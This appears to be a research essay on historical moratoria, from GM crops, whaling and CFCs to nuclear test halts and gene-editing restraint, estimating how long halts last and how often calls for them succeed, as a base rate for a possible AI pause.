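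Foreigners bore much of the cost of the EU's de facto GM moratorium. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that American industry groups put the loss to US exporters at about $300 million a year, though these groups had a strong incentive to give a high figure. European shoppers gave up almost nothing, because ordinary maize and soy were easy to get and GM food was only slightly cheaper.

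The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's moratorium on approving biotech products at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had existed, despite the EU's denials, and that 24 of the 27 products in dispute had suffered undue delays. The US government asked for permission to retaliate in 2008, then agreed to suspend the request. The US trade office's case summary, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, still lists the dispute as pending.

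GM planting in the EU stayed small even after approvals resumed. The EU allows farmers to grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that Spain has planted since 1998, according to *Spain* (2025), a US Department of Agriculture report. Anses, the French food safety agency, reports that EU farmers planted about 70,000 hectares of it in 2024, nearly all in Spain. Worldwide, farmers planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, about 3,000 times as much, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*.

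Most of those fields are in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, and Europe buys from those countries. Spain imports large quantities of GM products to feed its livestock. Europeans stopped growing the crops but kept using them, so the moratorium moved production abroad.

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law that will treat some gene-edited plants like conventional ones. The law does not ease the rules for plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. The GM seed business was built on those traits, and they remain under the old rules more than 25 years after the moratorium began.

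### Commercial whaling

The whaling moratorium covers every ocean, but the industry was already declining when it took effect. The International Whaling Commission, whose member countries set catch limits together, had allowed so much hunting that most commercial stocks collapsed. Demand was also falling because vegetable oils and petroleum products had replaced whale oil in most uses. Countries opposed to whaling joined the commission until they outnumbered the whaling countries, and in 1982 the members voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from 1986.

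Whalers killed about 66,000 whales in 1961 and 386 in 1989, according to *Almost Saving Whales* (2012), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. The moratorium doesn't account for the whole drop, because there were fewer whales left to catch and the International Whaling Commission had been tightening its limits since the 1970s.

The countries with the most to lose never fully stopped. The whaling treaty lets governments exempt themselves from a new rule by objecting to it, and Norway used its objection to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Japan killed about 1,000 whales a year under an exception for scientific research. By 2008 the world's annual catch was back to about 2,000. Governments subsidized the hunt, so by then they were defending a tradition more than a profit. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

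Neither side has won the three-quarters majority needed to change the rules. In 2010 the commission considered a compromise that would have legalized some commercial whaling but might have halved the number of whales killed. Anti-whaling groups helped defeat it because they would not give up a legal limit of zero, even for a smaller hunt.

### CFCs

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned them from most spray cans in the late 1970s. After scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production substantially, and in 1990 they made the treaty stricter.

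A few powerful chemical companies made most CFCs. One of them, DuPont, came to support the treaty because it expected worldwide limits to create a more profitable market for substitutes, which it was well placed to make. British spray-can manufacturers also dropped their opposition to regulation after Friends of the Earth organized a boycott. Harrison is unsure whether the boycott changed their minds or they, too, had noticed that profits were shifting to substitutes.

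The American government had good reason to act whatever other countries did. Harrison cites an estimate that the United States could have carried out the protocol alone for about $21 billion and gained some $3.5 trillion by preventing millions of deaths from skin cancer. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a company had little to gain by moving its factories to one of them.

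The CFC phase-out is the most successful global halt of a profitable product, but the companies that made CFCs could sell substitutes. Without a substitute to sell, DuPont would probably have fought the treaty much harder.

### German nuclear power

Germany's exit from nuclear power cost companies far more than the other halts did. Around the turn of the century, a government of Social Democrats and Greens decided to close the reactors gradually. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government let them run longer, which would have earned the energy companies an estimated €73 billion in extra profits.

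In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Large protests followed in Germany, and Chancellor Merkel's party faced state elections in which the Greens threatened to take its votes. She declared a moratorium and appointed a commission to review the ethics of nuclear power. The commission recommended phasing out nuclear power, and parliament approved this by a large majority. Several companies sued, including the Swedish utility Vattenfall, which demanded €4.7 billion. The government eventually agreed to compensate the companies.

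Germany also went through with its nuclear exit after its strategic interests changed. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and energy prices rose, Belgium put off closing its reactors and France invested more in its own. Germany still closed its last reactors in April 2023.

Germans could still get electricity from coal, gas, wind and sun, and from neighboring countries, but these substitutes had drawbacks. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that holding back nuclear power has sometimes led to tens of billions of dollars in losses and thousands of deaths a year in a single country, partly because burning coal pollutes the air. This harm is spread over millions of people, few of whom would connect an illness with a closed reactor.

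### Solar geoengineering experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that, if it worked well, its benefits could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Critics fear catastrophic side effects. Even if it worked, it would be hard to make money from, because people would enjoy the cooler climate whether they paid or not.

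Two university projects planned small outdoor tests. In September 2011 the British team behind one of them, SPICE, postponed a balloon flight to consult more people. The same day ETC Group, a campaign organization, published an open letter against the test, and more than 50 groups eventually signed the letter. The team cancelled the flight in April 2012. Its lead scientist, Matthew Watson, blamed a conflict of interest, since several engineers had applied for a patent on a stratospheric balloon.

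Harvard researchers planned the other test, SCoPEx. In 2021 they wanted to fly their equipment over northern Sweden to try it out, without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, demanded that they cancel the flight. About a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold, and Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

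No treaty required either team to stop. In 2010 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, invited governments to consider holding off on geoengineering, with an exception for small experiments. The invitation isn't binding, though Just Security, an online law journal, notes that people often call it a moratorium. There was also no quick substitute for geoengineering, since cutting emissions takes decades to slow warming.

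Little of the activity moved elsewhere. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells credits for cooling the planet, released less than ten grams of sulfur per flight from Mexico in 2022. Mexico banned such experiments the following January. The company had raised $750,000, very little for a technology whose benefits may run to trillions of dollars.

In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But vaccine makers might not have earned much more by finishing sooner, so they may have had little reason to fight the ethical rules that stood in the way. A halt on something very valuable to the public can be easy to keep if no company would profit much from it.

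### How much did protest contribute?

Harrison estimated how much protest, including public campaigning of all kinds, raised the chance of each outcome. He did not look at whaling.

| Outcome | Estimated contribution of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30 to 60 |
| European moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10 to 30 |
| German exit from nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
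| First national bans on CFCs | 5 to 25 |
| Stricter CFC treaty from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

If SCoPEx had a 20% chance of cancellation without protests, Harrison's estimate would mean that the protests raised that chance to between 50% and 80%.

These numbers are educated guesses. The GM estimate is the best founded, because Harrison put 70 to 80 hours into that case and surveyed six historians. He spent only two to four hours on each of the other cases, and he warns that he may have missed important history. He also discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI. He picked cases in which protesters had at least partly got what they wanted, so the table can't show how often protest works.

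His ranking is more believable than his exact numbers. Protest seems to have mattered most against a university team, which had a reputation to protect and little money at stake, and least in the one negotiation that involved most of the world's governments. The GM campaign succeeded against large companies partly by pressuring supermarkets, which could switch to other ingredients cheaply.

### What made costly halts possible

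The size of the profits explains surprisingly little about whether a halt holds. Germany went ahead with the most expensive halt even though the companies sued, while whaling countries openly got around a ban on an industry that needed subsidies. Lobbying didn't protect the GM companies either, though Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign.

It mattered more whether customers could replace what they lost. Europeans had ordinary crops, Germans had other power stations, and refrigerator makers had new chemicals. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy and are much harder to replace. Climate protests have brought forward some governments' targets but have not led any large economy to stop using fossil fuels. Harrison credits protest with a large part in Britain's stricter targets of 2019, but a target for 2050 requires little action now.

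Halts in a single region were also easier because the industry kept the rest of its market. Monsanto could still sell seed to American farmers, so the European moratorium was expensive but not ruinous. Supporters of a regional halt also got most of what they wanted without other regions' cooperation. Closing a German reactor reduces the risk of an accident there even if France keeps its own reactors running. Protecting whales and the ozone layer required worldwide cooperation, but whaling was shrinking and the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals were about to sell substitutes.

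A halt can also become easier to maintain over time. According to AI Impacts, builders of nuclear plants were learning to build them more cheaply until about 1970, when public opposition and stricter rules slowed construction. Builders then had fewer plants to learn from, and nuclear power fell behind other energy sources, which made it easier to do without. Officials also have little reason to lift a restriction, because the public blames them for approvals that go wrong but rarely notices benefits it never receives.

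None of these cases was a worldwide halt on a growing industry that had no substitute to sell. A worldwide AI pause would come close to being the first such halt, although customers could keep using existing models.

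## What starts a halt, how long does it last, and what ends it?

The table compares eleven halts in the order they began. Halts still running are counted up to November 2026. The figure in parentheses is how long the people who declared the halt originally expected it to last, where they gave any indication.

| Halt | Trigger | First alarm to halt | Who declared it | Length (first planned) | What ended it |
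|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Diplomatic opening | 4½ years from the 1954 fallout | Three governments, separately | 34 months (1 year, in the US offer) | Soviet tests |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Finding by insiders | 13 months from the Gordon Conference | Committee of scientists | 7 months (about 7) | Conference agreed on precautions |
| Dumping radioactive waste at sea, 1983 | Protest | 5 years from Greenpeace's campaign | Members of a treaty | About 10 years (2 years) | Became a permanent ban |
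| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Diplomatic opening | No new alarm | Soviet government | 19 months (about 5 months) | United States kept testing |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Protest, after whale stocks collapsed | 14 years from a UN call | Whaling commission | 40 years (4 years) | Still running |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Diplomatic opening | 2 years from the last Soviet test | Congress | 34 years (9 months) | Still running |
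| GM crops in the EU, 1999 | Protest | 3 years from the first imports | Twelve governments | Nearly 5 years (until new rules) | New rules |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | Finding by insiders | 4 months from the Malta conference | 39 flu researchers | 12 months (60 days) | Researchers declared their conditions met |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Accidents | 4 months from the anthrax incident | White House | 38 months (about 1 year) | New review framework |
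| Heritable editing, 2015 | Finding by insiders | 9 months from the first letters | Summit committee and Congress | 11 years (no date) | Still running, despite the 2018 births |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Suspected accident | 5 years from the start of COVID-19 | President | 18 months (120 days) | Still running |

The time between alarm and halt depends on which alarm counts as first. The recombinant DNA moratorium came 13 months after the Gordon Conference but 37 months after Robert Pollack's phone call to Paul Berg. The 2014 funding pause came four months after the anthrax incident but 37 months after Ron Fouchier announced his ferret results.

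### Triggers

The quickest halts usually followed news from inside a field. In the DNA, H5N1 and embryo cases, a researcher had just done something worrying, or colleagues had heard rumors that someone had done so, and a halt followed within 4 to 13 months. The researchers who would have to stop were among the first to understand the news.

The halt on human cloning began even faster. Ten days after a Scottish team announced Dolly, the sheep it had cloned from an adult cell, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked privately funded scientists to hold off too. Herzog and Parson report that the biotechnology industry's trade association agreed at once and that several scientific societies adopted five-year moratoria. This seems to conflict with Hank Greely's recollection that scientists never formally called for a moratorium on cloning.

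Accidents can bring a halt just as fast, though the argument has usually begun years earlier. Within days of the Fukushima meltdowns, Angela Merkel declared a moratorium that took Germany's seven oldest reactors offline, but an earlier government had already decided to phase out all the reactors. Fukushima did not persuade France to give up nuclear power. Virologists had been arguing over the ferret experiments for almost three years when the American laboratory accidents came to light.

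Opponents of a technology keep citing such events long afterwards. AI Impacts points to Fukushima and the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. It can't tell whether the events changed people's minds or just gave existing opponents a memorable example. The German and American histories suggest some of both.

Protest usually takes years to bring about a halt. Greenpeace began its campaign against dumping radioactive waste in 1978, and the treaty's members agreed to a moratorium in 1983. A UN conference recommended a ten-year whaling moratorium in 1972, a decade before the whaling commission voted for one. Protesters got faster results when they had a single target. In Kazakhstan, according to Harrison, the movement against nuclear testing began in 1989 and forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests scheduled for that year.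 The campaign against Harvard's balloon flight in Sweden succeeded in about a month.

Diplomatic openings started the three halts in nuclear testing. Relations between the powers had changed, or a new leader wanted them to. No new discovery about the danger prompted the halts, since governments had known about fallout for years.

The freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica began with a short, limited halt. In 1948 the United States proposed international administration of the continent, and Chile suggested freezing all claims for five to ten years instead. Talks stalled until scientists planned a joint research program there for 1957 and 1958. Governments then made a "Gentlemen's Agreement" that the research would not affect anyone's claims. The arrangement worked, which showed the countries that a longer halt was practical, and they wrote a similar rule into the 1959 treaty.

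These triggers often overlap. Public anger over fallout helped persuade the nuclear powers to negotiate in 1958, and protests against the tests in Kazakhstan contributed to the Soviet decision to stop testing.

### Halts without harm, and harm without halts

A halt can start without a disaster. In six of the eleven cases, the activity had not visibly hurt anyone: recombinant DNA, dumping at sea, GM crops, both flu cases before 2025, and embryo editing in 2015. Countries banned sinking low-level radioactive waste at sea even though scientists mostly thought it posed little risk. An expert panel had studied it for six years during the moratorium and found no evidence of significant effects.

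A disaster does not guarantee a halt either. Governments built thousands of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Harrison counts the bombings among the warnings that later helped protest movements, but that help came too late to stop the arms race. After an American test in 1954 killed a Japanese fisherman, the nuclear powers kept testing for more than four years and set a record for explosions in 1958.

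More recent alarms have had mixed results. The birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 led China to change its laws, but a later call for a global moratorium failed. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and many suspected a laboratory leak, yet five years passed before the United States suspended funding for gain-of-function research.

Halts are easier to find than alarms that didn't lead to one, because a halt leaves behind a declaration and usually published research. These examples show that harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a halt, but they can't show how much it raises the chance of one.

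### Estimating how long a halt lasts

Eight of the halts in the table stopped research or weapons testing, and the estimate starts with six of them. It leaves out the Soviet test halt of 1985, which no rival joined, and the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function funding, which is still recent. The results further down show what changes when either one is added. Four of the six have ended:

- recombinant DNA, after 7 months, counting up to the Asilomar conference
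- H5N1 experiments, after 12 months
- nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, after 34 months
- the 2014 funding pause, after 38 months

The other two halts are still in effect. Restraint on heritable editing has lasted about 131 months since the Washington summit of December 2015, and the American halt on nuclear testing has lasted about 410. The United States represents all the nuclear powers here because their halts depend on one another, so counting each country separately would make one case look like several.

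The four halts that ended lasted 23 months on average. This average underestimates how long halts last because it leaves out the two longest, which are still in effect. Counting those two as if they ended today would also give too low a figure. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they handle it with a survival curve, which shows the share of cases that last beyond each point in time.

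The curve starts at 100% and drops each time a halt ends. Its new height is its previous height multiplied by the share of halts that continued, out of all those that had lasted at least that long.

- At 7 months, five of the six halts continued, so the curve falls to 5/6, or 83%.
- At 12 months, four of the remaining five continued, and 83% × 4/5 is 67%.
- At 34 months, three of four continued, which leaves 50%.
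- At 38 months, two of three continued, which leaves 33%.

Half of the halts had ended within 34 months. The curve stays at 33% after that because no halt in the group has ended later, so it can't be used to estimate how long the remaining third will last.

A halt that is still running counts for as long as it has lasted and then drops out of the calculation. The halts on heritable editing and American testing have both passed 38 months, so they count at every step. The 2025 suspension of gain-of-function funding has run for only 18 months. If it were included, it would count as still in force at 7 and 12 months and drop out before 34, because it is not yet known whether it will last that long. The curve would then reach 54% at 34 months and 36% at 38, which would move the halfway point to 38 months.

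Other choices change the result as follows:

| Version of the calculation | Half have ended by | Share lasting beyond 38 months |
|---|---|---|
| The six halts as above | 34 months | 33% |
| The 2018 births end the editing halt, at 35 months | 34 months | 17% |
| The DNA halt runs to the June 1976 guidelines, 23 months | 34 months | 33% |
| Both of these changes | 34 months | 17% |
| With the 2025 suspension added | 38 months | 36% |
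| With the Soviet halt of 1985 added, 19 months | 34 months | 29% |
| Without the two running halts | 12 months | 0% |
| With six more halts from Herzog and Parson | About 10 years | 67% |

The median length of 34 months hardly changes with different end dates for the DNA and editing halts, because the third-shortest of the six halts is the 1958 test halt under each set of dates. The end dates have more effect on the number of long halts. If the births of gene-edited babies count as the end of the editing halt, only the American test halt has lasted more than 38 months.

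The 2018 births of gene-edited babies in China probably shouldn't count as the end of the halt on heritable genome editing. A single defection ends a halt if it leads the others to give up, as happened when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. No other scientist is known to have followed He Jiankui, who edited the babies' genomes as embryos. China imprisoned him, and the births seem to have made most other scientists more cautious.

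Secret defection is harder to account for, because some of the halts that look longest may already be over. If the American accusation that China conducted a nuclear test in June 2020 is right, China's halt ended after about 24 years, but outsiders kept counting it as intact.

### How little six cases can show

Even if these six halts were a random sample, they would leave the typical length very uncertain. Each halt would have an even chance of exceeding the true median length, so the chance that all six fall on the same side of it would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The median would therefore lie, with about 97% confidence, between the shortest halt, which lasted 7 months, and the longest, which has lasted more than 34 years.

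The six aren't a random sample, and the last row of the table shows how much the choice of cases matters. It adds the halts on dumping at sea, whaling and GM crops, a halt on drilling along the sea border between the United States and Mexico, and two in Antarctica, on territorial claims and on mining. All six additions lasted longer than any of the research and testing halts that ended. Most protected an arrangement that the participants could accept for decades, while the short halts mostly held back scientists who wanted to return to work.

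Short halts are also less likely to be remembered and listed, since few people study a suspension that collapsed after two weeks. Cambridge's moratorium on DNA research, which the city council first set at three months, is an exception. This bias partly explains why all six halts passed the six-month minimum for a coordinated AI pause. The 34-month figure is a fair starting guess for a halt on research that many participants want to resume, though anything from under a year to a decade would be unsurprising.

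### Planned exits

Nine of the eleven halts had an expected length. Only the recombinant DNA moratorium ended on schedule, and the other eight have each lasted nearly three times as long as planned, or longer. Officials expected the 2014 funding pause to last about a year, but it lasted more than three.

Two halts outside the table also lasted longer than planned. The ban on drilling along the sea border between the United States and Mexico was planned for ten years and lasted fourteen. In 1994 trade negotiators put off a dispute over patent and copyright complaints for five years, and governments were still extending that moratorium when Herzog and Parson wrote more than two decades later.

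A planned review ended a halt when the objection was about safety, precautions were available and the people who had stopped wanted to start again, as in the DNA, H5N1 and 2014 cases. Agreeing on how to contain a danger is evidently easier than finding out how large it is, since the first two halts ended with the risk still unmeasured. The scientists at Asilomar couldn't evaluate the hazards, and the flu researchers ended their moratorium before the American risk assessment was complete.

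Reviews did much less to end a halt where opponents objected to more than the risk. The 1985 assessment of dumping at sea reached no conclusion, and countries extended the moratorium indefinitely. In 1990 the whaling commission's scientists reported that whalers could safely hunt some species under quotas. The members kept the moratorium, saying they first needed a way to enforce the quotas, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. The voting rules helped opponents of whaling, because a zero catch limit stays in force until three-quarters of the members agree to change it.

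Ending a halt too early can also backfire. The flu researchers ended theirs after a year, having decided for themselves that their conditions had been met. At the one meeting that included a wider range of people, a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, said that lifting the moratorium was probably more dangerous than keeping it. Herzog and Parson think that the perceived lack of consultation, together with the laboratory accidents, led to the government's broader pause in 2014, which lasted three years.

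An open-ended halt needs a political decision to end it, so it may last because nobody makes one. EU governments asked for stricter rules on GM crops and resumed approvals after nearly five years, once the rules were in place. Heritable genome editing is supposed to wait until it is safe and society broadly agrees to it. These conditions are much vaguer, and no institution is responsible for deciding when they have been met.

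US government funding for research on human embryos stopped through neglect. In 1975 the government lifted a short moratorium on this funding but required an ethics board to review each proposal. The board's charter and budget expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so no proposal could be reviewed or funded. Congress formally prohibited the funding in 1985, then lifted the prohibition in 1993 at President Clinton's request. A new Republican majority restored most of it in 1995.

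### When defection ends a halt

The nuclear test halts of 1958 and 1985 ended because rivals would not observe the same restraint, but other halts survived even when some countries defected. Britain and the Soviet Union kept dumping radioactive waste at sea during the moratorium on it, and in October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan. The dumping treaty's members still agreed on a permanent ban that year. Britain had already stopped because its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste, and Russia gave up its plans after Japan promised to help pay for a treatment plant. The whaling moratorium likewise stayed in force for other countries after Norway and Japan resumed commercial whaling.

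Countries that had stopped dumping or whaling lost little when others continued, so they had no need to resume. In 1961, by contrast, the United States feared that it would fall behind if only the Soviets tested nuclear weapons. A halt is much more fragile when one participant can put the others at a disadvantage by breaking it.

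## How often does a call for a halt succeed?

The eleven halts compared above all began, so a success rate must also include the calls that never led to a halt. Nobody seems to have counted these across technologies. Researchers have mostly collected cases in which somebody did hold back.

### Collections of restraint

The longest list is by Matthijs Maas, who described it as about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis. It covers restraint that one party chose alone, that several parties coordinated, or that outsiders imposed. Maas rated each case for how strong the restraint was and how relevant the case is to advanced AI, and called the ratings subjective.

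The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay vary a great deal. A Soviet committee rejected OGAS, an early plan for something like an internet. The physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the planning stage. Nobody had called for a halt to mechanized sawmills in England, but for centuries hardly anyone built them because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

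The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. A company that drops a product because it might burn down its own factory would not qualify. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, and then investigate the promising ones. By October 2023 they had investigated three: solar geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more that AI Impacts considered plausible but had not investigated, including airships, fracking, recreational drugs and dietary restrictions.

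Herzog and Parson set the strictest conditions for their twelve moratoria. They left out mere proposals and required that the activity be well defined and that at least some supporters meant the suspension to be temporary or conditional. Each case also had to date from roughly the middle of the twentieth century or later, to have caused significant debate in the United States or internationally, and to have an adequate literature. The last two conditions favor famous cases, and leaving out proposals excludes every failed call for a halt. All twelve cases are therefore successes, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often such calls succeed.

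### Eighteen proposals for one technology

Herzog and Parson counted proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the field they cared most about. By 2016 they had found eighteen, from proposers including the editors of *Nature*, Greenpeace, a former British chief scientific adviser, and Parson himself with a colleague. None had led to a binding international halt on solar geoengineering. In 2013 members of a treaty on dumping at sea adopted a binding prohibition on marine geoengineering, with an exception for research on fertilizing the ocean, but neither the United States nor Russia belonged to that treaty.

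The eighteen proposals are hard to score, so they don't clearly show a success rate near zero. All of them would have suspended large-scale use of climate engineering, which nobody was doing or planning. One was the 2010 invitation under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments had already adopted and many people call a moratorium. Someone behind another proposal told the researchers that it wasn't a call for a moratorium. The eighteen could count as eighteen failures, as seventeen failures and one success, or as one long argument about a single technology.

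A single call for a halt can be just as hard to score as a success or failure. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper by Cook-Deegan for the US bioethics commission that was considering human cloning, describes one such case. In 1985 the Council for Responsible Genetics asked for an outright ban on heritable gene therapy. The NIH committee that reviewed such research refused and kept its existing wording, that it would "not at present entertain" proposals of that kind. The call failed, yet a de facto ban lasted for the next ten years. By 1997 a pregnancy meant to avoid an inherited mitochondrial disease was reportedly under way at a clinic that used no federal research money. Someone compiling a list could record this case as a failed call, a successful halt or an incomplete halt.

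Cook-Deegan also warns that some people say "moratorium" when they mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban." His example is the funding limits that Congress placed on fetal research. Congress intended them to be permanent, and they expired regularly only because the laws that contained them did. Counting these limits as moratoria adds successes of a somewhat different kind to the total.

### Biases in both directions

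Maas thinks people forget the weapons that nobody built. He adds in his Verfassungsblog essay that his own list may be too short, because governments may have considered and dropped other technologies without leaving a clear record.

Critics of the list say that many of its cases involve little restraint. Maas cites electric cars, which were about as common as gasoline cars in the United States around 1900. He attributes their decline partly to buyers seeing gasoline engines as more masculine. One reader found this deeply implausible and pointed to the poor batteries of the time. Another replied that culture and engineering were hard to separate, since buyers associated electric cars with women partly because the cars made shorter trips and needed no hand crank.

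The critics are right about several other cases. The American program to use nuclear explosions in construction ended mainly because costs rose, no commercial use emerged and the geopolitical reasons for it weakened, though AI Impacts lists the technology as one that people may have resisted. The US Senate cut off money for a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, in 1971 after more than thirty environmental, labor and consumer groups lobbied against it, but the project also had severe technical problems and rapidly rising costs. The American military stopped seeding clouds in the Vietnam War in 1972, two days after a journalist exposed the operation. Maas credits treaties with ending it, but a treaty against hostile weather modification did not open for signature until 1977.

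By the late 1950s Sweden could have built a nuclear bomb, but it formally gave up the idea in 1968 for a mix of reasons. A small arsenal offered little protection and might have drawn the country into a war, and the governing Social Democrats wanted the money for the welfare state. Public opinion had also turned against the bomb, and going ahead might have split the party. If many of the other abandoned nuclear weapons programs ended this way, they are weak evidence of how governments respond when asked to stop something they still want to do.

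Leaving out failed calls makes the success rate look too high, and forgotten cases of restraint don't fully offset this bias. Those cases matter for estimating how often people give up technologies for any reason, but they matter much less for the success rate of calls, because an inventor who quietly drops an idea isn't responding to one.

### Laplace's rule

A simple way to turn a handful of cases into a probability is a formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If a kind of event has happened s times in n cases, the estimated chance that it happens next time is

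(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's formula assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If the true rate is p, the probability of s successes in n attempts is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Averaging the possible rates, weighted by that probability, gives the formula. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a forecaster who has seen two successes in two attempts does not conclude that failure is impossible.

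Suppose four serious calls have led to a halt. The formula gives 42% (5/12) if there were ten serious calls in all, and 12% (5/42) if there were forty. The estimates differ only because more failed calls are remembered in the second case.

The climate engineering proposals give a more extreme result, because even the number of cases is in dispute:

| How to count the proposals | Successes | Laplace estimate |
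|---|---|---|
| Eighteen separate calls, all failures | 0 of 18 | 5% |
| Eighteen separate calls, with the 2010 invitation as a success | 1 of 18 | 10% |
| One call, which failed | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| One call, which succeeded | 1 of 1 | 67% |

The formula assumes that each case is an independent trial. The eighteen proposals concerned one technology, and their proposers were responding to the same debate and often to each other, so it is more reasonable to count the proposals as one call.

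The counts below therefore treat each dispute as one case unless a later call asked for something new. A call succeeds if most of the people or countries it addressed stopped within about five years. The time limit matters because a campaign that succeeds in 2040 would come too late to count in a forecast for the period to 2030. The counts show whether a halt followed a call, not whether the call caused it.

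### Calls by insiders

Scientists have several times asked their own field to stop:

- In 1974 Paul Berg's committee asked biologists to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, and they did.
- In 2012 flu researchers paused their H5N1 transmission experiments.
- In 2015 scientists asked their colleagues not to edit embryos for birth, and nearly all held back.
- From 2006 several climate researchers proposed a moratorium on climate engineering, and no formal one followed.
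- In 2019 a group that included two CRISPR pioneers asked for a formal global moratorium on heritable editing, and governments did not adopt one.
- In 2025 two scientific societies and a trade group asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, so far without result.

That is three successes in six, for which Laplace's formula gives an estimate of 50%. The 2019 and 2025 calls could be left out because they asked for a firmer version of restraint that already existed. That leaves three successes in four and an estimate of 67%. The flu researchers' pause could be left out instead, because they were mostly announcing their own pause and had few other people to persuade. That leaves two successes in five and an estimate of 43%.

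Failed calls by insiders are probably easier to find than other failures, because scientists tend to publish their calls in journals. Still, some must have been forgotten. If the list is missing as many failures as it has calls, the record would be three successes in twelve and the estimate 29%. A fair range is about 30% to 65%.

### Halts among rival powers

States have also asked their rivals to stop something, or faced public campaigns to stop it together:

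- In 1948 Chile proposed freezing Antarctic territorial claims for five to ten years. The treaty that did this came eleven years later.
- From the mid-1950s the Soviet Union and much of the public called for an end to nuclear tests, and the three nuclear powers suspended them in 1958.
- In 1976 the countries that govern Antarctica adopted a voluntary moratorium on mining while they negotiated a treaty about it.
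- In the early 1980s the American Nuclear Freeze campaign wanted the superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. They did not.
- In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and invited the United States to join, and the United States declined.
- In 1990 the Soviet Union tested for the last time, and France and the United States stopped in 1992.

Again three of six succeeded within five years, or 50%. The Antarctic mining moratorium was the easiest, because companies were already reluctant to invest until there were legal rules for mining. The Nuclear Freeze campaign failed to bring about a freeze, even though it collected several million signatures, won referendums in nine states and got a resolution through the House of Representatives. President Reagan did soften his language about nuclear weapons and later signed a treaty to reduce them.

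The record looks worse if each offer is judged by the immediate response. The United States and Britain kept testing nuclear weapons after the Soviets first stopped in March 1958. In 1960 the West rejected a Soviet proposal for a moratorium, and in 1961 Khrushchev rejected a Western proposal to stop atmospheric tests. The Soviet halt of 1990 also counts as a failure, because the United States kept testing for almost two more years. That leaves two successes in nine, which gives a 27% chance of success under Laplace's rule of succession.

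Diplomats make many offers that rivals refuse, and most of these are known only to specialists. Adding six forgotten failures to the original six cases would give an estimate of 29%, close to the result from counting immediate answers. A range of 25% to 50% seems fair, though four of the six cases involve the same weapon and the same two countries.

### Halts of profitable technologies

For products that companies were already selling, the answer depends mainly on whether the halt had to cover one region or the world.

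| Product | Where opponents did best | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| GM crops | EU stopped approvals after 3 years | No halt |
| CFCs | US banned most spray cans after about 4 years | Treaty after 13 years |
| Nuclear power | Germany, after more than 30 years | No halt |
| Commercial whaling | No separate regional case | Vote after 10 years |
| Fossil fuels | No halt in any large economy | No halt |

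Two of the four regional cases succeeded within five years, but that count is too generous because it includes each campaign only in the region where it did best. Campaigns against GM crops in the United States and nuclear power in France failed to stop those industries. Adding them makes two successes in six, which gives a 38% chance of success under Laplace's rule of succession. If six more failures have been forgotten, the count would be two in twelve and the chance 21%.

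None of the five worldwide cases succeeded within five years, which gives an estimated chance of 1/7, or 14%, by Laplace's rule of succession. Adding five more failures lowers the estimate to 8%. Without the time limit, whaling and CFCs would both count as successes, and the estimate would rise to 43%. Opponents of whaling called for a halt repeatedly for ten years before they had the votes. If five attempts were independent and each had a 14% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 54%. But attempts are rarely independent, since the companies and governments that defeat the first one are usually still there for the second.

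### Ranges for the base rate

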